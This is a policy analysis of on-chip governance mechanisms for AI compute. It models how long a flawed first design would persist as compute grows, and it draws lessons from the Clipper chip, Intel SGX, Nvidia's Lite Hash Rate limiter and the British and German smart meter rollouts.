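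This figure describes additions, while *g* describes the whole installed base, whose growth rate takes time to catch up. Epoch also estimates that the global stock tripled in 2025. If additions keep growing 2.5-fold a year, the stock will grow about 2.7-fold in 2026 and 2.6-fold in 2027, and then settle towards 2.5. This fits an Epoch estimate from November 2026 that computing capacity for 8-bit arithmetic grew 2.6-fold in a year. Over longer periods, growth has averaged 3.3-fold a year since 2022 for all the major chip designers, and 2.3-fold since 2019 for Nvidia alone. The 2.5 row is therefore a reasonable guide to the next few years if the boom lasts.

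The result also depends on what a regulator measures. According to the November estimate, capacity for running AI agents, which depends on memory and links between chips as well as arithmetic, grew 4.6-fold in the same year. If that pace continued, the flawed version's share of agent capacity would fall from 95% to under 5% in two years.

The formula can be checked against Nvidia's Ampere generation, which preceded Hopper. Ampere first appears in Epoch's data in the second quarter of 2020, and by the end of 2022 it made up 87% of the computing power of all Nvidia's AI chips. With *g* = 2.3 and *d* = 2.5, the formula gives 88% for that date and 17% for the end of 2024, when the actual share was 21%.

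The formula came out too low partly because Nvidia kept selling Ampere chips after Hopper arrived. Epoch's quarterly estimates show the first H100 sales in the third quarter of 2022, followed by sales of about 427,000 more Ampere chips by the end of 2023. Such overlap would also prolong the use of a flawed mechanism. If a fifth of the capacity sold in the first year after replacement still had the old version, then with 2.5-fold annual growth, the flawed share of total capacity after two years would be 18% instead of 13%. There would be 36% more flawed capacity for as long as the chips lasted.

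### How much flawed capacity remains

Ampere's share fell by three-quarters in those two years because the total computing power of other chips grew much faster. Ampere's own total rose slightly, from 7.4 × 10^20 to 8.2 × 10^20 operations per second.

The amounts of computing power involved are now much larger. The Decoder's *Global AI compute hits 15 million H100 equivalents, Epoch AI finds* reported in January 2026 that world capacity had passed the equivalent of 15 million H100s. Suppose every chip sold over the following two years carried a flawed mechanism and capacity grew 2.5-fold a year. The flawed chips would then have the computing power of about 79 million H100s. Three years after new chips switched to a replacement mechanism, the flawed chips would make up only 5% of total capacity, but they would still have more than five times the world's capacity in January 2026.

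A longer delay would increase the amount of hardware with the flawed version much more than it would increase that version's share. If engineers took three years to replace the flawed version instead of two, its share at replacement would rise from 84% to 94%, and the amount from 79 million to 219 million H100-equivalents.

How long a flawed first version stays in use depends on when operators retire their chips, and people in the industry disagree about how long chips last. BGR's *The Reason Why Data Center GPUs Have Such Short Lifespans* quotes an anonymous Google architect who puts the lifespan of heavily used GPUs at one to three years. It also cites Google's chief technologist for AI infrastructure, who says that the company's seven- and eight-year-old TPUs, its own AI chips, are still running at full utilisation.

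Operating records suggest that AI chips stay in use for many years. *How Long Does a GPU Last?* (Zeoli, 2026) reports that Google Cloud withdrew its last P100s nine years after the chip's launch, and Microsoft's Azure withdrew the V100 after eight. These dates show when the last machines were retired, so the typical chip may have been retired earlier. But Oak Ridge, a US national laboratory, ran 27,756 V100s at over 80% utilisation for five and a half years. At another American research cluster, staff replaced 0.36% of A100s and 0.82% of H100s a year, although those rates are based on only six replacements.

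Owners may still retire working chips if newer ones earn more for the same electricity, but scarcity currently gives them a reason to keep the old ones. *Какая амортизация GPU?* (2026), a Russian trade-press report, puts the price of renting an H100 at just under $2 an hour in January 2026 and close to $3 by August. In *Millions Watched Zuckerberg Sip A Guinness. Nobody Heard What He Said Next*, Feeley (2026) quotes Meta's chief executive saying he expects to keep using GPUs after the company has fully written them off, which takes 5.5 years for most of its servers. This evidence would no longer be a good guide to how long chips stay in use if demand for computing collapsed.

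| Service life of each chip | Flawed capacity starts to fall | Last flawed chip retires |
|---|---|---|
| 3 years | 1 year after replacement | 3 years after replacement |
| 6 years | 4 years after | 6 years after |
| 9 years | 7 years after | 9 years after |

While growth is fast, the flawed version's share depends little on how long chips last. With *g* = 2.5, its share two years after replacement is 13% if chips last forever and 10% if they last three years. This is why Epoch AI's *AI Chip Sales* can leave retirements out of its totals without much error.

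A chip can also stay in use after its maker stops supporting it. Zeoli notes that Nvidia dropped support for the generation that includes the V100 in CUDA 13.0, a version of its programming software released in August 2025. Firmware support may follow a different timetable, but an operator who keeps a chip for nine years can't assume that the maker will fix its security code for that long.

### When the share matters and when the amount does

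For a rule about most of the world's computing, the flawed chips' share of the total is the right measure. Suppose a regulator wants to know how many operations all AI chips perform, but the flawed meters record only half of them, which could happen if they ignored 8-bit arithmetic. With growth of 2.5 and all chips equally busy, the regulator's total would be 42% too low when the flawed design was replaced but only 7% too low two years later, an error many regulators could tolerate.

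A rule against a single secret project is different, because the project needs only enough chips for itself. Petrie designed the embedded off-switches to prevent unauthorised use of 10,000 or more chips, with a $1 billion clandestine project as the main example of an attacker. At Epoch's estimated price of $25,000 for an H100, $1 billion would buy 40,000 of them, leaving aside buildings and power. That is about 0.05% of the 79 million H100-equivalents in the example. If the project can defeat the flawed mechanism, its chips remain just as useful to it when the rest of the world buys better ones.

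The old chips may even become more useful over time. A Stanford report found that the price of running a model as good as GPT-3.5 fell more than 280-fold between November 2022 and October 2024, while hardware costs fell by about 30% a year. Cheaper hardware explains only about a factor of two of the drop. Lower profit margins may explain some of the rest, but better software and smaller models also let an old chip do more work.

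The share is still informative for one kind of secret project, the kind that threatens a government's lead over a rival. An old cluster threatens that lead less as the leading developers' clusters grow. But their progress doesn't make the old cluster any safer if the worry is a model that could help someone make a biological weapon.

### Where the old chips go

A worldwide share of 5% would also be misleading if the flawed chips ended up in the places that are hardest to inspect. Anyone planning to break the rules has a reason to look for flawed chips, and could build a cluster entirely from them.

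Export policy already sends older and slower designs to particular countries. Epoch estimates that sales of the H20, Nvidia's Hopper chip for China, rose from about 139,000 in the first quarter of 2024 to 325,000 in the fourth. By then, Nvidia was shipping Hopper's successor elsewhere. If Hopper had included a flawed mechanism, export rules would have steered new chips with that flaw towards a country where American inspectors have little access.

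Smuggling could have a similar effect. US prosecutors broke up a network that had smuggled at least $160 million worth of H100s and H200s between October 2024 and May 2025, or about 6,400 chips at $25,000 each. Epoch AI's *Data Insights* reports that China recorded $3.8 billion of server imports from Malaysia in 2024 and 2025, but Malaysia recorded only $0.6 billion of exports. Epoch considers this gap consistent with more than $3 billion of smuggled chips. Neither case shows that smugglers prefer old chips, and H100s were a recent product at the time.

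Resale is the weakest part of the argument. Five large American companies owned 71% of AI computing capacity at the end of 2025, up from 63% in early 2024. These companies are fairly easy to inspect. If they sold their old chips to thousands of small buyers, inspectors would lose track of many of those chips. But little public evidence shows who buys used AI chips, and high rental prices encourage the large companies to keep theirs. A fall in rental prices would be a warning sign that many old chips might soon be sold.

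### Is it enough to govern new computing?

Gomes (2026) is less worried about old hardware. *The Open-Weight Paradox*, from April, argues that governments should regulate chips instead of restricting open-weight models, which anyone can download and run. Gomes accepts that chips without any governance mechanism will operate for years, but considers this a real limitation, not necessarily a fatal one. In Gomes's view, governance has to cover only "the margin of new compute entering the ecosystem", because the ungoverned share will shrink as new chips arrive. Gomes compares this to the phase-outs of leaded petrol and ozone-damaging chemicals, which tolerated old equipment for years while holding new production to stricter standards.

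The formula supports the claim about shares. If from a certain date every new chip had a working mechanism, chips sold earlier would make up g^-t of capacity after t years. If capacity grows 2.5-fold each year, that is 40% after one year, 16% after two and about 6% after three. A flawed first version would delay this decline, because the new chips meant to dilute the ungoverned stock would themselves be unreliable for *d* years.

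The environmental comparison holds only for some rules. Damage to the ozone layer depends on total emissions, so a rule that eliminates 94% of them prevents most of the harm, but a secret training run can do all of its harm using the 6% of computing capacity that a similar rule would miss. Gomes proposes to deal with leftover chips through export enforcement, tracking and inspections, so in practice the argument depends on more than controlling new production.

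How much more depends on the rule. Gomes suggests three to start with:

- Chips keep a signed record of every training run above a certain size.
- The most capable models run only as attested copies, so that nobody can duplicate them without permission.
- Chips check in with an authority at regular intervals, and lose some of their abilities if they fail to.

A record of training runs would be useful even if it covered only 94% of capacity, although a developer with something to hide could train on older chips. Incomplete coverage would weaken the rule against copying much more. A thief who obtained a model's weights could run the model on any sufficiently large group of chips without the mechanism, so the amount of old hardware matters far more than its share of total capacity. Check-ins would provide no information about these chips, which were not built to make them.

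Gomes also considers the choice of initial rules the most consequential design decision. Rules that are too strict would produce false alarms and push users towards ungoverned chips, while rules that are too lax would make the system irrelevant. Yet Gomes also praises flexHEG for its programmable rules and expects governments to expand the initial set later, so a mistake in the rules should do less damage than a mistake in the circuits.

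The two positions are compatible for rules that determine what the hardware must contain. A regulator could change the size at which a training run needs a record at any time, but preventing copies requires protected memory that an owner cannot secretly restore to an earlier state. Gomes cites Keyfort, a research system that can move protected programs between machines in 0.7 seconds, but only tested with programs that have at most 16 kilobytes of stored state. A model with 10 billion parameters takes up about 20 gigabytes. The protected part might need to hold only a key and a counter, but engineers would have to settle that before tape-out. If the initial rules did not cover copying and a later treaty required chips to prevent it, the chips already sold might be unable to comply.

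### What can outlast the chips

The formula counts from the date factories stop shipping the flawed version. If the flaw is outside the circuits, factories may keep shipping it after a new chip generation arrives. Suppose a maker puts the same licence issuer's public key into three successive generations, each sold for two years, so that customers can keep one licensing system. If chips last six years, the matching private key has to stay secret for twelve years after the first sale. Theft of that key would expose all three generations, including chips whose circuits had no fault.

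If each new generation of chips had to keep a flawed communication protocol for compatibility, close to 100% of chips would continue to use it, however fast capacity grew.

Legal definitions can also last through several chip generations. Export category 3A090 was created when Nvidia was still selling more A100s than H100s, and it remains in force now that Nvidia has begun shipping Rubin, three generations after the A100.

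## What happened when controls were built into earlier hardware?

Governance mechanisms for AI chips have no track record, but companies and governments have built controls into other hardware and dealt with the results. Five well-known cases are the Clipper encryption chip, Intel's SGX, Nvidia's limit on cryptocurrency mining, and the British and German smart meter programmes. These cases are not a random sample. They over-represent controls that ran into trouble, because controls that work for years without problems attract little attention. They can show that a kind of mistake or repair happens, but not how often.

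### Clipper: a fault in silicon that few people bought

The White House announced the Clipper chip in April 1993. It was meant to give Americans strong encryption for telephone calls while still allowing police wiretaps. Cryptographer Matt Blaze's *Key Escrow from a Safe Distance* describes a tamper-resistant module that could replace the chips used for DES, then the standard cipher. Before two Clipper chips could communicate, they exchanged a Law Enforcement Access Field. This field held a copy of the key for that conversation, encrypted with a second key that was unique to the chip and also held by the government. An agency with a wiretap warrant could use that second key to recover the conversation key and listen in.

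The designers settled most of the design before outsiders could examine it. The National Security Agency designed the cipher, Skipjack, and kept it secret. The cipher and the access field were built into the hardware, so changing either would have required new chips. When the government adopted the design as a federal standard in February 1994, it did not know whether a user could keep the encryption and escape the wiretap, or whether many people would buy a chip to which the government held a key.

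Blaze, then at AT&T Bell Laboratories, showed in *Protocol Failure in the Escrowed Encryption Standard* (1994) that two devices built to the standard could hold an encrypted conversation without giving the government a usable copy of the key. He did not need to break the standard's cipher, Skipjack, so it did not matter that its 80-bit key had about 17 million times as many possible values as the 56-bit key of DES.

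People disagreed about how much the finding mattered. Blaze had tested a prototype of Tessera, a related product for encrypting email and stored data, according to a news article archived by EFF, a digital-rights group. An AT&T spokesman argued that Clipper was different because it produced the access field during a live call and the user could not reach it. NIST (1994), the US standards agency, replied to Blaze's draft that the technology met its basic design objective and that nobody in the private sector had to use it.

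NIST's reply is reasonable only if the government mainly hoped to catch suspects who bought an ordinary secure telephone and never thought about the access field. In that case, the flaw did little damage. The chip was unreliable against people who were trying to avoid a wiretap, but fixing the flaw would not have stopped them, because they could also have bought another encryption product.

The government had abandoned Clipper by 1996. Nobody corrected the chips already made, but there were few of them because the product never reached a mass market. The case supports part of the argument against fixing a design early, since the designers misjudged what users could do and built the mistake into hardware that could not be updated. But the design did not become entrenched, because so few people had bought it that nobody lost much by giving it up.

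Clipper also supports the idea that attacking a prototype can reveal faults before a product spreads. Blaze found the flaw as an unpaid volunteer with a prototype card. If the government had invited such tests before it adopted the standard, it would probably have learned about the flaw while it could still change the design.

### SGX: the chip maker moved on but the discs could not

Intel introduced Software Guard Extensions (SGX) in 2015 with its sixth-generation Core processors, according to Hackaday's *SGX Deprecation Prevents PC Playback Of 4K Blu-ray Discs*. SGX is a trusted execution environment that lets a program set aside private regions of memory, called enclaves.

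Other companies soon relied on SGX for copy protection. Ultra HD Blu-ray, a disc format for 4K films, also appeared in 2015, and its copy protection required SGX on a PC. The protection was meant to stop the computer's owner from copying the film. That owner's position is closer to an AI chip owner's than to an outside hacker's, because in both cases the control is meant to stop the person who has the hardware.

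Ultra HD Blu-ray playback on PCs depended on Intel's SGX, but the companies behind the disc format could not know how long Intel would keep SGX in home computers. Over the next few years, researchers found many vulnerabilities in it. gHacks' *Intel's dropping of SGX prevents Ultra HD Blu-Ray playback on PCs* (2022) reports that Intel's datasheets for 11th- and 12th-generation desktop processors list SGX as deprecated. An Intel support article confirms that computers with 11th-generation or newer Core processors cannot play Ultra HD Blu-ray discs. Intel kept SGX in its server processors.

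Nobody restored playback on the newer machines. CyberLink, which makes the PowerDVD player, decided that supporting the discs on newer processors and the latest versions of Windows was "no longer feasible". It advised customers who wanted to keep watching their discs to stay with seventh- to tenth-generation processors and compatible motherboards. Because playback depended on the hardware's security features, these customers had to keep their older hardware even though researchers had repeatedly broken its security.

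Intel sold SGX in five generations of consumer processors and then removed it, so the company was not locked in. However, the copy protection on discs already in people's homes could not be changed. As with QWERTY, the hardest investment to change belonged to people who did not design the machine.

The case shows the risk that a supplier will drop a commercial security feature after a government has written a rule around it, which is almost the opposite of lock-in. If a treaty accepted attestations only from one company's trusted execution environment, and the company left that feature out of its next generation of chips, the new chips could not comply. The parties would have to amend the treaty or keep using older chips, which might have known weaknesses. Nvidia has so far kept extending its confidential computing, but it does so to serve paying customers.

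A goal-based certificate would reduce this risk, and a regulator could require a maker to support the feature for a set number of years. A treaty partner whose only evidence came from attestation would need that guarantee more than film collectors did, because the collectors could buy a separate disc player and the treaty partner would have no substitute.

### Lite Hash Rate: revised in months, pointless within two years

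Nvidia's limit on cryptocurrency mining is the closest of the five cases to an AI chip mechanism. Nvidia also makes AI chips, and it built the limit into the same kind of processor. The limit recognised one type of calculation and slowed it down. At the time, the cryptocurrency Ethereum paid people called miners to perform huge numbers of calculations known as hashes. A graphics card's hash rate determined how much it could earn, so miners competed with video-game players for scarce cards.

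Nvidia released the first card with a hash rate limiter, the RTX 3060, in February 2021. HEXUS's *Nvidia announces GeForce RTX 30 series LHR graphics cards* indicates that this limiter soon proved weak. Nvidia replaced it with a revised version in mid-May and extended the limit to three more models later that month, under the name Lite Hash Rate.

AnandTech's *NVIDIA To Extend Ethereum Throttle to GeForce RTX 3080, 3070, & 3060* explains that the revised cards had new firmware that required a recent driver, the software through which a computer controls the card. Owners therefore could not escape the limit by installing a driver that predated it. Nvidia delivered this simple form of rollback protection about three months after the first version. People who favour an early start could reasonably cite this as an example of fast iteration.

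However, NVIDIA's *A Further Step to Getting GeForce Cards into the Hands of Gamers* says that the reduced hash rate applied only to newly made cards, so the revision did not affect those already sold. The RTX 3080 had been on sale without a limit since September 2020, about eight months before the limited version appeared. Ethereum ended mining in September 2022, about sixteen months after that version appeared. If NVIDIA had sold the card at a steady rate throughout those two years, a third of the buyers would have received one without a limiter.

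Miners could also tell which cards to avoid. Nvidia had its partners print the Lite Hash Rate label on the box so that customers would know what they were buying, but the label also helped miners find the older cards without the limit. AnandTech lists no limited version of the more expensive RTX 3090, so miners with more money could buy that instead. If an AI chip mechanism were introduced partway through a generation, buyers who wanted to avoid it would likewise choose chips without it.

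Nvidia revised the limiter again, but miners had defeated it by the middle of 2022. They were motivated by money and did not have the resources of a state. Ethereum then stopped using mining to verify transactions, so the limiter no longer served a purpose.

Ethereum's developers had planned for years to end mining, and only the date was uncertain. Nvidia could therefore expect its mining limiter to be useful only briefly and still think it worthwhile. Under Liebowitz and Margolis's scheme, this looks more like first-degree path dependence than an avoidable error. Critics could still use the case to show how quickly a workload can disappear.

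The limiter also did little harm once it was obsolete, because it targeted only Ethereum mining and gamers lost nothing when mining ended. A fixed set would cause more trouble, because it would keep restricting connections between chips even after developers had learned to train large models without those connections. A regulator that expects the mix of workloads to change can therefore ask what a mechanism would still prevent once its original purpose had gone.

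### Britain: millions of meters ahead of the network

Britain's smart meter programme has the most detailed public record of the five, partly because auditors examined it repeatedly. A smart meter records energy use every half hour and sends the readings to the energy supplier. The official figures include both gas and electricity meters, so a home that uses both fuels counts as two meters.

In 2012, the UK government set a first technical standard for smart meters, called SMETS1. It planned a shared communications network that would connect every meter to every supplier, but encouraged suppliers to start installing meters before the network existed. According to the National Audit Office's *Rolling out smart meters* (2018), the government wanted consumers to benefit sooner and suppliers to learn from early experience. Until the network was ready, each supplier ran its own communications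 system.

When the government finalised the first standard, SMETS1, it acknowledged that it would need a second version, SMETS2, so that any supplier could operate any meter from the day of installation. Under the 2011 plan, suppliers would have moved to SMETS2 by June 2014. But the first SMETS2 meter went into a home in July 2017, and suppliers took another ten months to install the first 10,000. The requirements for the network and the new meters had become more complicated than expected.

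While everyone waited, suppliers kept installing the first version, and the government kept raising its forecast.

| Date | First-generation meters installed | Forecast of the final number at that date |
|---|---|---|
| July 2013 | 0.4 million | 5.4 million |
| November 2016 | 5.3 million | 8.0 million |
| June 2018 | 12.5 million | 14.2 million |

By mid-2018, Britain had more than twice as many first-generation smart meters as originally forecast. The auditors found that the government could not stop installations without disrupting the companies that made and fitted the meters. The rules also encouraged suppliers to continue, since these meters counted towards their legal obligation to install smart meters. The government proposed August 2017 as the date to stop counting new ones, then postponed it four times, to December 2018.

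The suppliers had little incentive of their own to solve the problem. The auditors noted that a supplier wants the meters to work for its current customers, but gains less from making sure they still work after those customers switch to a competitor. This fits the premise that those who could improve a design may not gain enough to pay for the change.

About 70% of first-generation smart meters lost their smart functions when customers changed supplier, because the new supplier could not communicate with them. That put almost 9 million of the 12.5 million meters at risk. In June 2018, 943,000 smart meters were already working only as traditional meters, and their owners had to choose between a cheaper tariff and a fully working meter.

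The problem kept growing after the better design became available. The National Audit Office's *Update on the rollout of smart meters* (2023) shows 1.9 million smart meters in traditional mode at the end of 2018 and 4.6 million at the end of 2020, almost a fifth of the total. The number then fell to 3.0 million by March 2023. Some of these meters had other problems, such as a poor signal, so switching supplier does not account for all of them.

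### How Britain corrected the meters

The main correction was made remotely, so households did not have to do anything. The Data Communications Company (DCC), which runs the shared network, connected first-generation meters to it by translating messages between the two systems.

Remote correction probably saved a great deal of money. In 2021, sending a supplier's own installer to fit a gas and an electricity meter cost an average of £256. If every home with first-generation meters had two, replacing all 12.5 million meters would have taken 6.25 million visits and cost about £1.6 billion, not including the new meters.

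Moving the meters was still slow. The government expected suppliers and DCC to finish by the end of 2022. By May 2023, they had moved 11 million meters and had about 4 million left. DCC had warned that it might be unable to move more than 500,000. DCC's *Conclusion to SMETS1 Consultation*, which followed a consultation in September 2024, gives a later total of 12.29 million. For the last group, DCC's *SMETS1 Closure, proposal to close migrations for MOC (Secure)* reports about 5,279,000 meters moved and 154,000 still available to move. DCC's *Conclusion to SMETS1 Consultation on MOC (Secure) Decommissioning Timetable* dates that proposal to July 2025, thirteen years after the government set the first standard.

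Part of the difficulty arose because the government did not require a single meter design. A single design might have made it easier for suppliers to operate one another's meters, but it could also have created a single point of failure and discouraged innovation, so the government left manufacturers some freedom. They then interpreted the first standard differently. DCC says it had to connect "many hundreds of hardware variants" to the network, and calls the work one of the most challenging things it has attempted.

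A goal-based certificate for AI chips could create the same difficulty, because each additional design may need its own fix if something goes wrong. The problem would grow as more companies designed their own chips.

Software could not fix every problem with the meters. Many communicate over 2G and 3G mobile networks, which will close by 2033. POST, the UK Parliament's science and technology office, cites a National Audit Office estimate that 7 million smart meters could lose coverage. Rules that took effect in May 2026 require suppliers to take all reasonable steps to replace by 2033 the first-generation equipment that would stop working, according to *Supplier Smart Metering Installation Targets* by Ofgem, the British energy regulator.

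Suppliers must also replace older communications hubs, which connect a home's meters to the network. Second-generation systems have these hubs too, so waiting for the second version would not have avoided the problem completely. But an installer can replace the hub without replacing the meters, much like the replaceable network card that Petrie and Aarne suggest for AI chips.

### Was the early start a mistake?

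How much blame the British decision deserves depends on the date. In 2012, officials knew that the first version of the meter had a serious limitation, but they expected to replace it within about two years and did not know that the second version would arrive three years late. By November 2016, 5.3 million flawed meters were in place and the delay was plain. Allowing millions more after that looks closer to an error that officials could have corrected. Even then, if they had stopped installation, suppliers might have lost trained installers and manufacturers might have lost orders.

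The auditors criticised the government for speeding up the rollout without assessing the economic effects. Most of the largest benefits depended on a future energy system and would arrive between 2020 and 2050, so they did not require a fast rollout. In 2018 the government calculated that finishing a year later would reduce the programme's net benefits by about £150 million, less than 3% of the expected £5.7 billion. A 2019 analysis put that loss at about £490 million out of £6 billion, or 8%.

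Both estimates suggest that a short pause would have cost much less than the programme was worth. But they concern delays to a programme already under way, so they do not directly show whether the government should have waited in 2012. The government replied that without a firm deadline, suppliers would have invested too little and kept asking for more time. The same argument could apply to chip makers, who might welcome any reason to postpone a feature that their customers do not want.

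The early start did lasting damage, but it did not ruin Britain's smart meter programme. At the end of 2025, smart and advanced meters made up 71% of all meters in homes and small businesses, according to the Department for Energy Security and Net Zero's *Smart Meter Statistics in Great Britain* (2026). Of these, 7.7% were working only as traditional meters.

### Germany: certification first

Germany waited to begin its main smart meter rollout until it had a certified secure gateway, the device that sends a meter's readings to the outside world. It therefore avoided installing millions of meters that it already expected would need a different communications system. Its aim was also narrower than Britain's. The National Audit Office noted in 2018 that Germany had chosen to require smart meters only for customers more likely to benefit financially.

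German metering operators were legally required to install smart meters at 20% of the required locations by the end of 2025. MyBusinessFuture's *Bernau Utilities Hit 20% Milestone* (2026), a trade-press article that cites the national regulator, puts the result at 20.2%. The country as a whole barely met the target, and many operators were far behind. Regulatory figures in heise online's *Smart meter rollout* show that 488 of 813 operators, or 60%, missed the 20% target. Counting voluntary installations reduced this to 434, still more than half.

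In March 2026, the German regulator opened proceedings against 77 companies, beginning with those that had not started installing smart meters (Bundesnetzagentur, 2026).

These percentages cannot be compared directly with Britain's 71%, because Germany's quota covers only some customers. The slow progress also doesn't show how much delay certification caused. Westnetz, a large operator, had equipped 34.8% of its required locations, while operators with fewer than 30,000 metering points averaged 8.2%. The same certification rules applied to both, so something else must explain that gap. Small operators may have lacked staff, money or experience in buying the equipment.

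Germany's experience is therefore weak evidence about the benefits of waiting. The country avoided Britain's mistake, but its rollout figures do not show whether its meters are more secure or will need fewer corrections. The figures do show that certifying a design is not enough to get it installed. A government that delayed an AI chip mechanism to perfect it would still have to persuade or compel owners to use it.

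The large number of metering operators also makes coordination difficult. *Smart-Meter-Rollout und Marktkommunikation* (2026), a survey by the German consumer federation vzbv, started from an industry list of 1,162 operators. The regulator's figures cover fewer operators, but still enough to make coordination difficult.

### How AI chips differ

The cases differ from AI chips in who has to adopt the control, how quickly the hardware changes and who wants to defeat it. The last column gives the argument each case supports best.

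| Case | Who had to adopt it | How quickly the hardware changed | Main adversary | What it supports |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clipper | Makers and buyers of secure communications equipment, who were free to refuse | Abandoned after about three years | A user avoiding a wiretap | Testing prototypes; the fault was permanent, but the design was not locked in |
| SGX for films | Many PC buyers, one processor maker and the companies behind the discs | A new processor generation roughly every year | A PC owner copying films | Lock-in of the discs' copy protection, not of the chip |
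| Lite Hash Rate | Many gamers and miners, supplied by one chip designer | First revision in about three months, on new cards only | Miners seeking profit | Fast iteration, with no correction for old cards |
| British meters | 72 suppliers in 2018, and millions of households | About 6% of smart meters replaced a year in 2026 | Outside attackers | Lock-in, followed by a slow and incomplete correction |
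| German meters | More than 800 operators | Still in the first large rollout | Outside attackers | Neither; it shows that waiting does not guarantee adoption |
| AI chips | One dominant designer and a few very large buyers | Capacity grows about 2.5-fold a year, but chips can last nine years | Anyone from a smuggler to a state that holds the chips | |

Britain is the best evidence for lock-in because the government knew about the fault, had planned a replacement and still could not easily stop installing the flawed version. Nvidia's Lite Hash Rate is the clearest case of rapid revision. Both cases are mixed, though, because iteration rescued part of Britain's entrenched system, while Nvidia's quick revision left the old hardware untouched.

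AI chips should be easier to correct than meters because a regulator could reach most AI computing capacity through five American companies. In Britain, DCC had to work with the meter manufacturers and every energy supplier, and the number of suppliers rose from 16 in 2012 to 72 in 2018. The German figures suggest that the remaining chip owners would be harder to reach, and that a correction might stall if the large companies sold their old chips to many small buyers.

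AI hardware is also replaced much faster than smart meters, at least as a share of the total. *Smart meters in Great Britain, quarterly update June 2026* (2026) reports that large suppliers replaced 1.5% of their smart meters in the second quarter of that year. At that rate, replacing them all would take about 17 years.

The first-generation meters' share therefore fell slowly. Britain had about 15 million of them in spring 2023, or 46% of all its smart meters, and 13 million, or 32%, at the end of 2025. If a first generation of AI chips had started with 46% of total capacity, and that total had grown 2.5-fold a year, its share would have dropped below 4% over the same period.

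But the number of first-generation meters fell by only about 13% in that time, and the number is what matters for a rule against a single secret project.

The greatest difference between these five controls and those proposed for AI chips is that none of the five had to withstand a state that owned the hardware and wanted to defeat it. The people who beat Clipper and Lite Hash Rate had far fewer resources than a state, which suggests that a first version for AI chips would need much stronger protection if it were meant to withstand states. The British meters are also a poor guide to how owners of AI chips would respond to a correction. DCC could update a meter remotely because the household had no reason to resist, whereas a state with a secret cluster could disconnect it from the internet before the update arrived.

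## Would waiting avoid the problem?

A government that postpones a mechanism avoids building the wrong one too early, but the delay helps only if someone learns something useful before the decision comes up again. Economists worked out this reasoning in the 1970s for irreversible decisions.

### What an open option is worth

Arrow and Fisher (1974), in *Environmental Preservation, Uncertainty, and Irreversibility*, considered whether to develop wild land when the future benefits were uncertain. The owner could preserve the land this year and develop it next year, but could not develop it and restore it later. Fisher and Hanemann (1985), in *Quasi-Option Value*, explain that immediate development looks more attractive than it is if a planner uses today's average estimates and ignores the chance to decide later with better ones. Arrow and Fisher called the correction for this error quasi-option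 value, and it works like a notional tax on developing now.

The economist Claude Henry published a related result in the same year. Rauchs and Willinger (1996), in *Experimental Evidence on the Irreversibility Effect*, describe it as a prediction that a rational person who expects more information before a later choice will take a less irreversible position today. Their experiment on portfolio and investment decisions strongly supported the prediction.

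In *Investment under Uncertainty* (1994), Dixit and Pindyck applied similar reasoning to companies deciding when to buy equipment. Bernanke's *Irreversibility, Uncertainty, and Cyclical Investment* (1980) had already stated a simple rule for such cases, that a company should invest only when waiting would cost more than the information gained is worth.

These arguments do not justify delay in every case. Arrow and Fisher wrote that irreversibility reduces the benefits of an action, "which are then balanced against costs in the usual way". The OECD lists the opportunity to learn as a separate condition, alongside uncertainty and irreversibility. A government that would know no more in three years than it does today would gain nothing from waiting.

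### Two designs and two periods

Suppose a government has to choose between two designs for a mechanism. Only one is right, and at first each is equally likely to be right. The right design is worth b1 in the first period and b2 in the second, while the wrong one is worth nothing. Replacing a wrong design costs s, which is less than b2.

If the government builds one of the designs straight away, it finds out whether it chose correctly with probability p. It may not find out, because a meter that a cheat has defeated can give the same readings as one that works. If the government waits, it gets nothing in the first period but learns which design is right with probability q. Otherwise it has to guess in the second period. The expected values are:

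- Building first: ½b1 + ½b2 + ½p(b2 - s)
- Waiting: ½b2 + ½q × b2

The last term for building first is the gain from discovering a wrong design and replacing it. Building first is therefore at least as good as waiting when:

b1 + p(b2 - s) ≥ q × b2

Let b1 be 4, b2 be 10, and s be the cost of replacement. If building and waiting are both certain to reveal the answer, building first is worth 12 - s/2 and waiting is worth 10, so the government should build first if replacement costs 4 or less. If waiting reveals the answer only half the time, waiting is worth 7.5, and the government should build first if replacement costs 9 or less.

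| Chance that waiting reveals the answer | Highest replacement cost at which to build first, if building always reveals the answer | Highest replacement cost at which to build first, if building reveals it half the time |
|---|---|---|
| 100% | 4 | None; waiting is better even if replacement is free |
| 75% | 6.5 | 3 |
| 50% | 9 | 8 |
| 40% or less | Any | Any |

If replacement is impossible, building first is worth 7 and fully informative waiting is worth 10. A planner who ignored learning would value waiting at only 5, because the government would still be guessing in the second period, and would wrongly decide to build. The difference of 5 between the two values of waiting is the quasi-option value. *What's the Option?* (Traeger, 2013) explains that Dixit and Pindyck measure something slightly different. Their option value would be 3 here, which is how much better it is to be free to wait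 than to have to build now or never.

With these numbers, even a government that could never replace its choice should build at once if waiting had less than a 40% chance of revealing the answer.

A landmark server costs far less to replace than a key wired into the circuits, so the answer on whether to wait will not be the same for every part of a mechanism. A government could reasonably start with location checks that use existing keys and delay adopting a fixed set of keys.

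### What time reveals and what it does not

The result depends heavily on p and q, which differ from one unknown to another. Fisher and Hanemann call learning independent if information arrives with time or from separate research, and dependent if it comes only from doing the project. Biologists can study the medicinal properties of a plant without clearing the forest it grows in, but an oil company usually has to drill to learn whether a site has enough oil. Dependent learning strengthens the case for building something. Charlier shows in *Effet irréversibilité et information endogène* that the usual reason for caution can disappear if only an irreversible commitment produces new information, and illustrates this with the release of genetically modified organisms.

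Pindyck (1993), in *Investments of Uncertain Cost*, makes a similar distinction for construction projects. A company learns how physically difficult a project is only by working on it, but government regulations that affect its costs change whether or not it builds. Most of the unknowns about AI chip mechanisms fall into the same two groups.

| Unknown | Does time alone reveal it? | What could reveal it sooner |
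|---|---|---|
| Whether the rules cover remote customers | Yes, but a later government can change the answer | An early decision by the agency |
| How developers will train and run models | Mostly | Measurements in cooperating data centres |
| Security flaws in circuits and boot code | No | Paid attacks on prototypes |
| False alarms and running costs | No | A trial on thousands of working chips |
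| Whether a state laboratory can extract a key | No, and selling the chips may not reveal it either | Tests by a friendly government's own laboratory |

The rules are the best example of something designers can learn by waiting. Anyone who put off designing a licensing scheme in 2024 knew by November 2026, without building a chip, that BIS wanted to restrict remote customers. But what designers learn may not stay true. A designer who waited for the AI Diffusion Rule before starting work would have designed for a rule that BIS never enforced. In the model, q should therefore be the chance that waiting produces an answer that still holds when the chips are in use.

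Unlike Pindyck's construction company, a government writes some of the rules itself. If an agency delays a mechanism until the rules are clear, and delays the rules until it knows what the mechanism can do, waiting will not settle either question. Treaty negotiators could get stuck similarly, since states may refuse a limit on training until somebody shows that inspectors could verify it.

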